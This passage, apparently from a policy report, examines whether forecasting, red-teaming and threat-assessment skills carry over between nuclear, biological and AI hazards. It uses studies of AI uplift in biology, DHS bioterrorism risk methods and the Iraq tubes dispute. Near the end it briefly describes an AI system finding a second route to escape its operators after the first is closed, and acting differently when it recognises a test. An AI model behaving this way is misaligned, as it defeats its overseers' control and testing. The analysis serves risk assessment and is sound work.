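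Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better scores on AI may therefore come as much from general optimism about technology as from knowledge of AI. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of experts to make repeated forecasts about AI, and in 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

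Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Structured surveys of experts also pool judgements in this way. A joint body that wanted better short-range forecasts could probably get most of the benefit by combining estimates and checking them against trends, which would take few staff.

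### Why both sets of results can be right

The forecasting results conflict less with the transfer experiments than they seem to, because forecasting a rare event is a different task from recognising one. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Calibration depends partly on habits that suit any subject, such as checking how often similar events have happened and correcting for past errors. Thorndike and Woodworth's best participant did something similar when estimating areas. Diagnosis, or working out what is happening in a particular case, requires knowing which cues matter.

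Suppose a joint body receives 100 reports of suspicious powder in a year and two are real attacks. A generalist who knows only the usual rate gives each report a 2% chance of being real. A specialist studies the details, gives four reports a 50% chance each and dismisses the other 96. If the two real attacks are among those four, both the generalist and the specialist are perfectly calibrated.

Tournaments often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

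Generalist: 0.02 × (1 − 0.02)² + 0.98 × (0 − 0.02)² = 0.0196

Specialist: 0.04 × 0.5² + 0.96 × 0² = 0.0100

To be sure of finding both attacks, the generalist would have to send teams to all 100 places, while the specialist would have to send them to only four. Yet both scores look excellent, and they differ by less than 0.01.

The tournament may have hidden some differences of this kind. The institute says its simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A person can score well on such questions without knowing much about the subject. Participants also answered questions written by others, whereas an analyst at a joint body would often have to work out what to ask.

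The results also don't show that forecasting skill can be taught on one hazard and used on another. Superforecasters earned the title through their past accuracy, so they may have been unusually able to begin with. Thorndike and Woodworth noted in 1901 that people may be good at two tasks because of inborn ability rather than because practice at one improved the other. This distinction would matter to a joint body that planned to retrain its virologists as forecasters, though not to one that only wanted to hire good forecasters.

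All of this evidence comes from short-term questions, since no one can yet score forecasts of catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The 2025 follow-up checked whether more accurate participants held different views about long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero.

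Waiting until 2100 might not settle the argument either. If no AI catastrophe had happened by then, the result would fit the superforecasters' 2.1% estimate only slightly better than the experts' 12%, because the superforecasters had given that outcome a 97.9% chance and the experts 88%. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would end up only about 53% confident in the superforecasters'. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and should at least show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about the worst risks.

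## Does skill in red-teaming one hazard carry over to another?

Research on transfer suggests that much of a red team's skill will stay in one field. A forecaster can often do well by knowing how frequently similar events have happened, but a red team has to find a particular flaw in a particular system, plan or judgement, which is closer to diagnosis. However, a red team also spends much of its time organising the exercise, and that work is similar for every hazard.

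### A red-team exercise, step by step

The table follows three very different exercises through the same six steps.

| Step | Mock assault on a nuclear site | Critique of an intelligence estimate | Test of an AI model for biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Choose the material the attackers must reach | Choose the conclusion to challenge | Choose which harmful abilities would matter |
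| Model the adversary | Decide how many attackers there are and whether an insider helps them | Work out how a foreign government sees its own position | Decide how much biology the user knows |
| Gain access | Get past guards, fences and alarms | Obtain clearances and the original evidence | Obtain the model |
| Attempt the harm or challenge the judgement | Reach the material | Build a rival explanation of the evidence | See how far the model's help takes the user |
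| Score the result | Record whether the defenders stopped the team in time | Judge whether the conclusion still stands | Compare users who have the model with users who don't |
| Report it | Tell the operator where the defences failed | Tell the analysts and their readers | Tell the developer and decide what to publish |

An experienced organiser could write the rules for any of these exercises, such as who may do what and when everyone must stop. Choosing what to test takes more knowledge of the hazard. In *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US research partnership, advised the US government to define which abilities would be dangerous before designing tests for them. They added that a threshold suited to AI models of proteins might not suit models of small molecules or genomes. If the scope of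 a test has to change that much within chemistry and biology, a nuclear expert would probably need help to set it.

A red team can use the same checklist of an adversary's goals, money, skills and patience for every hazard, but it needs domain knowledge to work out what that adversary could do. Ten people with rifles, for example, are a serious threat to a nuclear store, but the rifles won't help them grow a virus.

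Skill at gaining access probably transfers well between buildings. A team that can talk its way past the guards at a nuclear store could try the same approach at a virus laboratory, after learning the safety rules. The skill would be much less useful for testing an AI model, because the developer may provide access. The organiser then has to decide how much influence to give the developer, a trade-off they could learn about from work on any hazard. EBRC notes that an independent team may give a better idea of what a real attacker could achieve, while a developer may direct the team towards problems it already worries about.

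Red-team exercises differ most across hazards when the team attempts the harm. In a mock assault, the team can stop when it reaches the nuclear material, because that is enough to show that the guards failed. In a biological test, a page of instructions proves little unless someone can tell whether they would work. A generalist might mistake a fluent but useless answer for a dangerous one, or overlook a short answer that solved the one problem holding an attacker back. Someone challenging an intelligence estimate also needs to know enough about the country and its weapons to suggest another explanation that fits the evidence.

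Scoring and reporting each require both general skill and domain knowledge. Anyone can learn to set the criteria in advance and hide from the assessors which group a result came from, but specialists have to say what counts as success. EBRC advises against circulating results widely until developers whose models probably share a weakness have had a chance to fix it. The same rule would suit a weakness in the locks at several nuclear sites. But EBRC also warns that detailed results could help people misuse a model, and it takes domain knowledge to judge which details would help them.

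A generalist could therefore manage much of an exercise, provided that specialists chose the target, checked the attempt and set the standard for success.

### Do general challenge techniques improve judgement?

People who critique intelligence estimates use techniques that are supposed to work on any subject. One is to assign a group member to be devil's advocate and argue against the group's preferred view. Another is dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates two plans based on opposing assumptions. If such techniques improve judgement even when the critics know little about the hazard, a joint body could use one team of critics for every hazard.

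The early evidence favoured devil's advocacy. Schwenk's 1990 review found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk report that both techniques had also improved group performance compared with relying on experts without organised disagreement. This suggests that groups should challenge their experts, but it doesn't show that the challengers could do without the experts' knowledge.

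Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first held the assigned view and that the second disagreed with it, but didn't know the third's opinion. The sincere minority led to more and better solutions than any of them. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for their existing views.

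This is a problem for a joint body that wants to rotate its staff through the role of critic. A nuclear engineer told to attack an estimate about engineered viruses may not know enough to have an opinion, and would only be pretending to disagree. A virologist who really disagreed with the estimate would probably make a better critic.

Two other experiments suggest that real differences within a group matter. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Devil's advocacy reduced their tendency to stick with a losing choice when the members started with different preferences. *The dissemination of critical unshared information* reports an experiment on groups whose members each knew some facts that the others didn't. Groups in which every member preferred a different option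 considered more of those facts, and decided better, than groups with a single dissenter. People from different fields would bring different facts to a red team, which is a reason to include some outsiders alongside its specialists.

Agencies can also find it hard to make dissent routine. US intelligence tried to institute devil's advocacy in the mid-1970s, after the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* (Marchio, 2023) describes this as a failed attempt whose lessons contributed to later efforts such as the Red Cell, a unit created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to challenge prevailing analysis.

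Intelligence agencies also train their analysts in structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to reduce bias. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), designed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies.

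This procedure can give odd results. Suppose investigators want to know whether a laboratory infection was an accident or an attack. Nine pieces of evidence support an accident and two count against it, while one piece supports an attack and one counts against it. An analyst who followed ACH strictly and weighted every piece equally would favour an attack because fewer pieces count against it.

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier randomised trial of ACH by Dhami, Mandel and other colleagues. They trained half of 50 intelligence analysts in the technique and gave all 50 the same problem, with four possible explanations and 12 pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others and reasoned less consistently. Each analyst's probabilities for the four explanations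 should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial was small, and the groups' methods differed less than the researchers had intended. In the untrained group, 80% drew up a similar table without being told to, and most of the trained analysts ignored the advice to count only inconsistencies. But the researchers supplied the evidence, so the analysts relied less on their own subject knowledge than they would in ordinary work. Any benefit from a general method should have had a good chance to appear under those conditions.

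Other tests also give little support to ACH. In a trial with 191 law students, those trained in ACH and those who only received information about bias gave similar estimates of a suspect's guilt. Dhami and colleagues then tested whether the layout of ACH's table affected confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The 161 students and staff at a British university were less likely to show the bias when the explanations ran down the side instead of across the top. ACH's own layout had no such benefit. In a further study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts didn't show the bias, so ACH may address a problem that many analysts don't have.

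RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* is somewhat more favourable to structured techniques. In a limited sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used them considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. This was not an experiment, so the analysts who used the techniques may already have been more thorough.

Some simpler prompts seem to help. The National Academies describe a procedure in which physicians are asked for reasons against the explanation they favour, which lets them make better use of what they know. A generalist could ask for such reasons about any hazard, but would need a specialist to provide them.

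### The uplift study as a portable method

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers can express the result as a ratio:

uplift ratio = share who succeed with AI ÷ share who succeed without it

A ratio of 2 means that people are twice as likely to succeed with AI as without it. Nothing in the formula is specific to biology, so in principle a red team could apply it to any hazard that people might cause with an AI system's help.

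*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually realistic example. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate.

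The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The uplift ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The range is wide because very few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

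Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

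Someone who learned to run this biology trial could reuse much of its design for chemistry or computer security. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups. They mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors couldn't tell who had used AI. They counted people who dropped out as failures and recorded partial progress, which proved useful when so few people finished.

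The tasks themselves would be of little use for another hazard. People who knew the laboratory had to choose harmless substitutes for dangerous materials and set the standard for each task. On the second day, they relaxed the pipetting standard that participants had to meet before moving on, because few were meeting it. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, they lowered the threshold for producing the virus because they had supplied too little DNA for the original target. A trial designer without laboratory experience would have struggled to tell whether these changes were reasonable.

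Even specialists misjudged how hard the work would be. Subject experts and superforecasters who were surveyed predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, both far too high. The researchers also expected novices to find growing cells difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those without AI succeeded. Specialists can know how to do a task without knowing how well beginners will do it, so a joint body would need to run pilot studies for each new hazard.

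For some hazards, a safe task that resembles the dangerous one would be hard to find. Computer security teams can attack an isolated network, but there is no obvious harmless equivalent of building a nuclear weapon. Researchers could test calculations and plans on paper, but that would leave out the infrastructure that Panofsky considered the main obstacle for terrorists. The formula doesn't apply at all to an AI system that acts against its operators by itself, because there is no person for the system to help, so testers would have to watch what the system does.

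EBRC expects a similar division within chemistry and biology. It thinks that methods of measuring uplift would probably work for many kinds of AI model, but that each kind would need its own test questions.

### How narrow is a specialist's knowledge?

A joint body that put one biologist on each red team might still lack the knowledge it needed. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment has failed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who took the test averaged 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the use of anything except AI and their colleagues. For the questions without images, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model, reports an expert average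 of 21.1%.

These scores look worse than they are because of the marking. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and people get credit only if they pick out every true one and no false ones. Suppose a question has seven statements and an expert judges each correctly 80% of the time. If mistakes on different statements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

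0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

A novice who judged 65% of the statements correctly would score about 5%, and someone guessing at random would score 0.8%. This rough calculation suggests that the experts know a good deal but have gaps. The strict marking is reasonable for a red team's purposes, because one wrong step can also ruin a laboratory procedure.

The test's creators found that the best AI system outperformed 94% of the virologists even in their own sub-areas. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on that year's International AI Safety Report, the system was OpenAI's o3. If virologists have gaps in their own sub-areas, a red team that needs detailed advice on a particular laboratory problem should look for someone who has worked on that problem. But the scores are only indirect evidence that virologists' expertise is narrow. They don't show how much worse the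 virologists would do outside their sub-areas, and they may be low mainly because the questions are difficult.

### Could AI systems supply the missing knowledge?

If AI systems know more than most virologists, generalists might be able to consult them instead of a specialist. On written questions, generalists can get quite a lot of help from AI. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several AI models from mid-2025 and compared their answers with those of novices who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, and those with AI outscored experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices averaged 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher than novices with AI on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

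Only ten people took these written tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI, so the exact figures may not hold for other novices. Still, the large difference on the virology test suggests AI could help a generalist do some of the reading and checking that a red team needs.

The laboratory trial is a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence. Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement in the main outcome, even though they chose their models partly for their scores on tests like the Virology Capabilities Test and ran them without the usual safety filters. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The notes on the International AI Safety Report describe AI's success at virology questions as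 a step towards the hands-on knowledge that used to take years of experience, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that the Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

The written tests are probably a fair guide to how much AI would help a generalist on a red team criticise a plan at a desk, but a poor guide to whether that generalist could judge what a novice would achieve at a laboratory bench.

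Even in desk work, a generalist may not know when to trust an answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people were overconfident with or without AI, and those with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. AI systems alone also often outscored novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best system scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. In such cases the generalist adds little to the answer and may make it worse by rejecting good advice.

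Part of AI's benefit may come from finding the right source. In a longer virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the published paper the problem was based on. Those without AI scored 58.2% and those with it 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed AI's advantage, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. If they are right, a specialist could give a generalist much of the same help by recommending a paper, which takes far less time than joining the team.

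A red team that tests an AI system has another reason to keep a specialist, because the system may repeat its mistakes when it checks its own answers. A model from another developer might catch more errors, but the team would still need someone who could tell which model was right when the two disagreed.

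## Do methods and analysts of threat assessment carry over from one hazard to another?

A joint body has to judge which dangers are most serious before it can decide what to test or prepare for. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to do part of this by using a technique from nuclear engineering to rank the germs that terrorists might release. Outside reviewers told DHS to stop relying on the results, and the dispute that followed shows which parts of the method worked for bioterrorism.

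### From reactors to bioterrorism

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates risk by multiplying the probabilities along a chain of events, then weighting the result by the harm at the end. Engineers developed it for complicated machines that rarely fail, and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied it to nuclear power plants on a large scale. Engineers usually draw an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail.

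Suppose, using invented figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in every 1,000 years of running a reactor. The emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and when it does, the containment building fails one time in 10. The chance of a release in any year is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If the release would kill 500 people, this branch adds 0.0005 expected deaths a year. Analysts repeat the sum for every other branch and add up the results. They have to watch for events that could cause several failures at once, such as an earthquake that breaks the pipe and disables the pumps. But pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to estimate many of the steps from records, even though meltdowns are very rare.

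DHS finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006, under a presidential directive that required a new one every two years. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how it worked. Dozens of experts on biological weapons estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a particular target and pathogen, acquire the pathogen, and so on. Models estimated how many people would fall ill or die. DHS then ranked 28 agents by risk, 27 of them natural and one a strain of anthrax engineered to resist several drugs.

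The bioterrorism method might have been extended to other hazards. A second directive called for a single assessment of all CBRN threats, and DHS intended to use the method as the foundation for its later work, perhaps including work on chemical and nuclear terrorism.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its method for assessing bioterrorism risk. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) lists mathematical mistakes and models that were far more detailed than the data could support, and it raises more basic doubts about how DHS had modelled terrorists. Parnell, who chaired the review committee, and four other members wrote that the method should not be extended to chemical, radiological or nuclear threats in its existing form.

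### An attacker who adapts

The committee's main objection was that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who, unlike a faulty pump in a reactor, can study a country's defences and plan around them. DHS had asked experts to set the probabilities of terrorists' choices before running the model. The committee thought the probability of each choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose attackers can use route A, which succeeds with probability 0.4, or route B, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Either would cause 1,000 casualties. Experts think there is an 80% chance that the attackers will choose A and a 20% chance that they will choose B, so the expected casualties from an attack are

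0.8 × 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 380

A new defence would cut route A's chance of success to 0.1. If the 80/20 split stays fixed, expected casualties fall to 140. But attackers who always pick the better route would have used A before the defence and would switch to B afterwards. Expected casualties then fall only from 400 to 300.

The mistake can also lead officials to buy the wrong defence. Suppose that for the same money they could stockpile a treatment that halves casualties on both routes.

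| Expected casualties | No new defence | Defend route A | Stockpile the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' choice fixed at 80/20 | 380 | 140 | 190 |
| Attackers always pick the better route | 400 | 300 | 200 |

With fixed choices, defending route A looks like the better purchase. Against attackers who adapt, the treatment prevents twice as many casualties.

Parnell and colleagues also argue that the DHS method would have dismissed the risk of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given low probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it using aircraft, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing, because any one plot can be very unlikely beforehand, and a low figure for it does no harm if analysts add up the risks from all the other possible plots. The problem in the example comes from holding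 the attackers' choices fixed when the defences change.

Replying to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the experts had considered terrorists' aims and intelligence when they gave their probabilities, and that a committee member had defended this idea at a meeting. It also cited a poll in which risk analysts disagreed about whether probabilistic risk assessment suits terrorism. DHS was defending its own work, but the committee's chairman had been promoting one of the alternative models at conferences.

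The first reply works for describing today's risk, since 80/20 may be a sensible estimate of what attackers would do now. But to evaluate a defence, DHS would have to ask the experts again what attackers would do if that defence existed. If they changed their answer to 20/80, expected casualties after defending route A would be 260, much closer to 300 than to 140. Asking again would be a reasonable fix for a handful of defences, but doing so for hundreds would take a lot of interviewing.

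DHS's better objection was that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists know which attack would do the most damage. Even the government's modellers couldn't always predict that. In the example, attackers who failed to notice the new defence would keep using route A, and expected casualties would fall from 400 to 100. The value of a defence therefore depends on what a particular group of attackers knows and believes. A general model can take that information as an input, but someone who studies the group has to supply it.

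The borrowed method needed major changes for a hazard with an adversary, but the committee didn't think DHS had to invent a new one. Parnell and colleagues recommended alternatives that used decision analysis and game theory, and drew on experience in the military and private companies. General methods can carry over if someone first checks that their assumptions fit the new hazard.

Of the reviewers, Parnell is a systems engineer, and his four co-authors were a physician, an operations researcher and two statisticians. They did not need to know much microbiology to notice that terrorists can change their plans. Their detailed criticisms seem to have been less reliable, at least by DHS's account. DHS complained that the committee had assessed disease models proposed for the 2008 edition instead of those it had used in 2006, when only six of the 28 agents went through a contagion model. Parnell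 and colleagues answered that nothing in the 2008 edition would have changed their verdict. Experts in method were probably good at finding the large flaw in the assessment's structure and worse at checking the biology.

### Ranking within a hazard and comparing between hazards

DHS reported each agent's risk as a share of the total risk from bioterrorism, which it set at 100. A score of 30 for anthrax would mean that anthrax accounted for 30% of that total, but it wouldn't show whether bioterrorism was a bigger danger than a nuclear attack. The committee wanted DHS to stop presenting results this way. DHS replied that White House staff had asked for relative rankings and that it could easily restore the absolute figures.

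Those absolute figures might have been less trustworthy than the rankings. DHS admitted one mathematical error, in the expected number of attacks. It did not affect the rankings, because it cancelled out when DHS divided each risk by the total. But DHS calculated that the error would have changed the absolute risk by a factor of two, and the committee thought the factor was ten. A joint body that wanted to compare the risk from germs with the risk from bombs would need absolute figures, in which errors of this kind would not cancel out.

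The extra detail in the method may not have added much either. Parnell and colleagues wrote that no pathogen on the list, not even anthrax, had enough clinical data to support such elaborate models, and that the results gave an illusion of precision. DHS pointed out that it had drawn on more than 2,800 articles. It had also ranked the agents with a much simpler scoring method, which matched 75% to 80% of the main results, and took this agreement as confirmation. The agreement also suggests that a joint body could get most of a ranking from a simple exercise, though two methods can agree because they share the same bad inputs.

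### Which hazards contain an adversary?

For the purpose of choosing a method, a hazard contains an adversary if something in it looks for ways around defences. Most of the hazards a joint body would cover can occur with or without an adversary.

| Hazard | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Reactor accident, false alarm | War, theft of material, sabotage |
| Biological | Natural outbreak, laboratory leak | Deliberate attack |
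| AI | Malfunction | Criminal use, a system that works around its controls |
| Asteroids and volcanoes | All | None |

The method for assessing a reactor accident should therefore carry over better to a laboratory leak than to the theft of plutonium, even though the theft is closer in subject. A joint body could have one group of analysts who specialise in accidents and another who specialise in attackers, each working with experts on the particular hazard. Some cases would still be hard to assign to either group. Viruses, for example, respond to drugs by evolving resistance, but they can't anticipate a defence, and biologists may be able to estimate the pace of resistance from past outbreaks.

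An AI system belongs in different parts of the table depending on what goes wrong. If it misreads a medical scan because of a flaw in its training, engineers can treat the failure much like a pump failure. If a criminal uses it to plan an attack, the criminal is the adversary. The hard case is a system that pursues a goal and tries different ways past whatever blocks it. If such a system could escape its operators' control by two routes, and it finds the second after they close the easier one, closing that route has reduced the risk much less than a tree with fixed probabilities would predict. This is true whether or not the system has anything like intentions.

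Baum and Barrett's fault tree for superintelligence included the system's goals and whether anything would deter it, so they did not treat the system as a simple machine. But anyone who put fixed probabilities on each barrier would risk repeating DHS's mistake. The game theory suited to analysing terrorists could help, although knowing what terrorists want would be of very little use in predicting what an AI system would do. Testers would have to study the system itself, and a system that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

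### Who was right about Iraq's aluminium tubes?

Analysts may move between hazards less easily than methods do. A famous and unusually well-documented dispute before the Iraq War shows which analysts got a technical question right.

In early 2001, US intelligence discovered that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. They might have been bodies for artillery rockets or rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme since 1991.

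A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reviewed the dispute in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq. It described the purpose of the tubes as largely a technical question, and said analysts knew the important facts or could have learned them. That makes the case a fairer test of expertise than most intelligence failures.

| Group | Expertise | Purpose of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
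|---|---|---|---|
| CIA's joint weapons centre | Several kinds of weapon, including centrifuges | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Army's National Ground Intelligence Center | Conventional munitions | Centrifuges | Not its speciality |
| CIA's outside reviewers | Building centrifuges | Centrifuges | Not reported |
| Energy Department | Centrifuges | Rockets | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Foreign affairs | Rockets | Unconvinced |
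| Post-war investigators | Evidence from inside Iraq | Rockets | No |

The Army's specialists made the worst mistake, judging in September 2002 that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets, partly because they thought the walls were too thick. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. The Army centre's two main rocket analysts didn't know the Nasser's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in a report in August 2001. The analysts said they had never received it.

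*Technical Difficulties* (Levi, 2004), citing the Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation, reports that the Army centre had compared the tubes with two American rockets instead. One of them, the Mark 66, used the same alloy as the tubes, according to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003). The Senate committee called the centre's performance a "serious lapse", and the Robb-Silberman commission agreed. These analysts were the government's official experts on conventional weapons, but they didn't know enough about this particular rocket despite their general knowledge of rockets.

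The centrifuge specialists disagreed with each other. The CIA analyst who argued most strongly that the tubes were for centrifuges had worked on the American centrifuge programme until 1985. Albright, who had publicised the experts' dissent before the war, reports that this programme used a very different design. In July 2001 the analyst presented his case to experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), some of whom had built and run aluminium centrifuges in the 1970s. They spent much of the meeting explaining his errors. He had left the end caps and an internal baffle out of his calculation of the rotor's weight. After Energy Department experts pointed this out, he made the weight fit by assuming that Iraq would machine the walls down from 3.3 millimetres to one. Critics began to think that he had designed a centrifuge to fit the tubes.

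Other centrifuge experts sided with the CIA, however. A passage quoted by National Review describes a red team from Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose members had built centrifuges and thought the tubes were better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. Albright, by contrast, writes that virtually all the centrifuge experts who evaluated the case rejected it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Whichever is right, experience building centrifuges qualifies someone to judge whether a tube would work in one, but not whether it would be better suited to something else, which also requires knowledge of Iraqi rockets.

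The Energy Department and the IAEA did know. Inspectors had seen thousands of these tubes in the 1990s, and after the 1991 war Iraq had declared 160,000 of the same size and alloy. The department also worked out that the tubes would make very inefficient centrifuges. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce one bomb a year, and a prototype centrifuge it had built before the war could do four or five times as much work as each of these.

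So deep expertise mattered only when it was in the right subject. Moving from centrifuges to viruses would be a far bigger change than the move between centrifuge designs that seems to have misled the CIA's analyst.

### Who gets heard

The right specialists still lost the argument. CIA analysts became more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because the Army's "national experts" said they didn't suit rockets. The CIA ran tests without the Energy Department. The CIA's centrifuge expert later told the Senate committee that it left the department out because the CIA had paid for the tests and wanted to prove some things. A contractor's tests in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak for centrifuges. The CIA objected to the contractor's methods, received a correction, and decided that the tubes were strong enough.

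Albright explains that about ten intelligence agencies then had one vote each on the official estimate of October 2002, and that agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges far outnumbered those with some. A standing technical committee on nuclear intelligence did not evaluate the tubes. According to the passage in National Review, the Energy Department sent a representative who wasn't a technical expert and couldn't explain its position convincingly. A joint body that settled technical disputes by a vote of its divisions could easily make the same mistake.

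A persistent generalist could have made some useful checks with little specialist knowledge. Albright points out that 25,000 centrifuges would require 25,000 upper bearings, 25,000 lower bearings and 50,000 end caps, and nobody had seen Iraq buying these. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high, but the Energy Department had obtained an American quote of $19.27 for tubes made to looser standards. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

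Despite its expertise on the tubes, the Energy Department wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, including reports of a uranium purchase from Niger, but the documents behind those reports turned out to be forgeries. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

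The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth. It contributed little technical analysis, but it accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and judged the remaining evidence for itself. It thought the evidence showed at most a limited effort to rebuild, and in October 2002 it warned that the Niger documents might be fakes. This one success could have been luck, but generalists in a joint body would need to do roughly the same thing. They would need to know which specialists to trust on a technical question and notice when those specialists went beyond it.

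The same estimate was wrong about biological and chemical weapons. The commission found that analysts began with a reasonable suspicion that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to rebuild its nuclear programme, and gradually stopped questioning it. In the biological case, they believed an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented an account of mobile weapons factories. Separate agencies shared this assumption, so a mistaken belief can spread without a joint body. But if one staff assesses every hazard, fewer outsiders can notice a mistaken belief that affects all the assessments.

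### Knowledge that isn't in the documents

The CIA suspected centrifuges partly because Iraq had asked for extremely precise tubes. Post-war investigators attributed the precision to engineers who feared the head of Iraq's weapons industry, who made unreasonable demands, and tightened the specifications to appear to be fixing the rockets' poor accuracy. Analysts could not have learned the engineers' motive by studying the tubes' metallurgy.

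Vogel warns in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* that intelligence analysts have similar blind spots about biological weapons. According to Patel's write-up of a 2013 talk, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge, which people can write down, and forget the tacit knowledge, such as hands-on skill, that a weapon also requires.

In the extracts from her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* collected in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a related case. She argues that specialised knowledge is especially valuable because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, and she considers lack of access to that knowledge the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a team hiding from detection can't easily organise itself in the ways that help scientists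 learn from each other.

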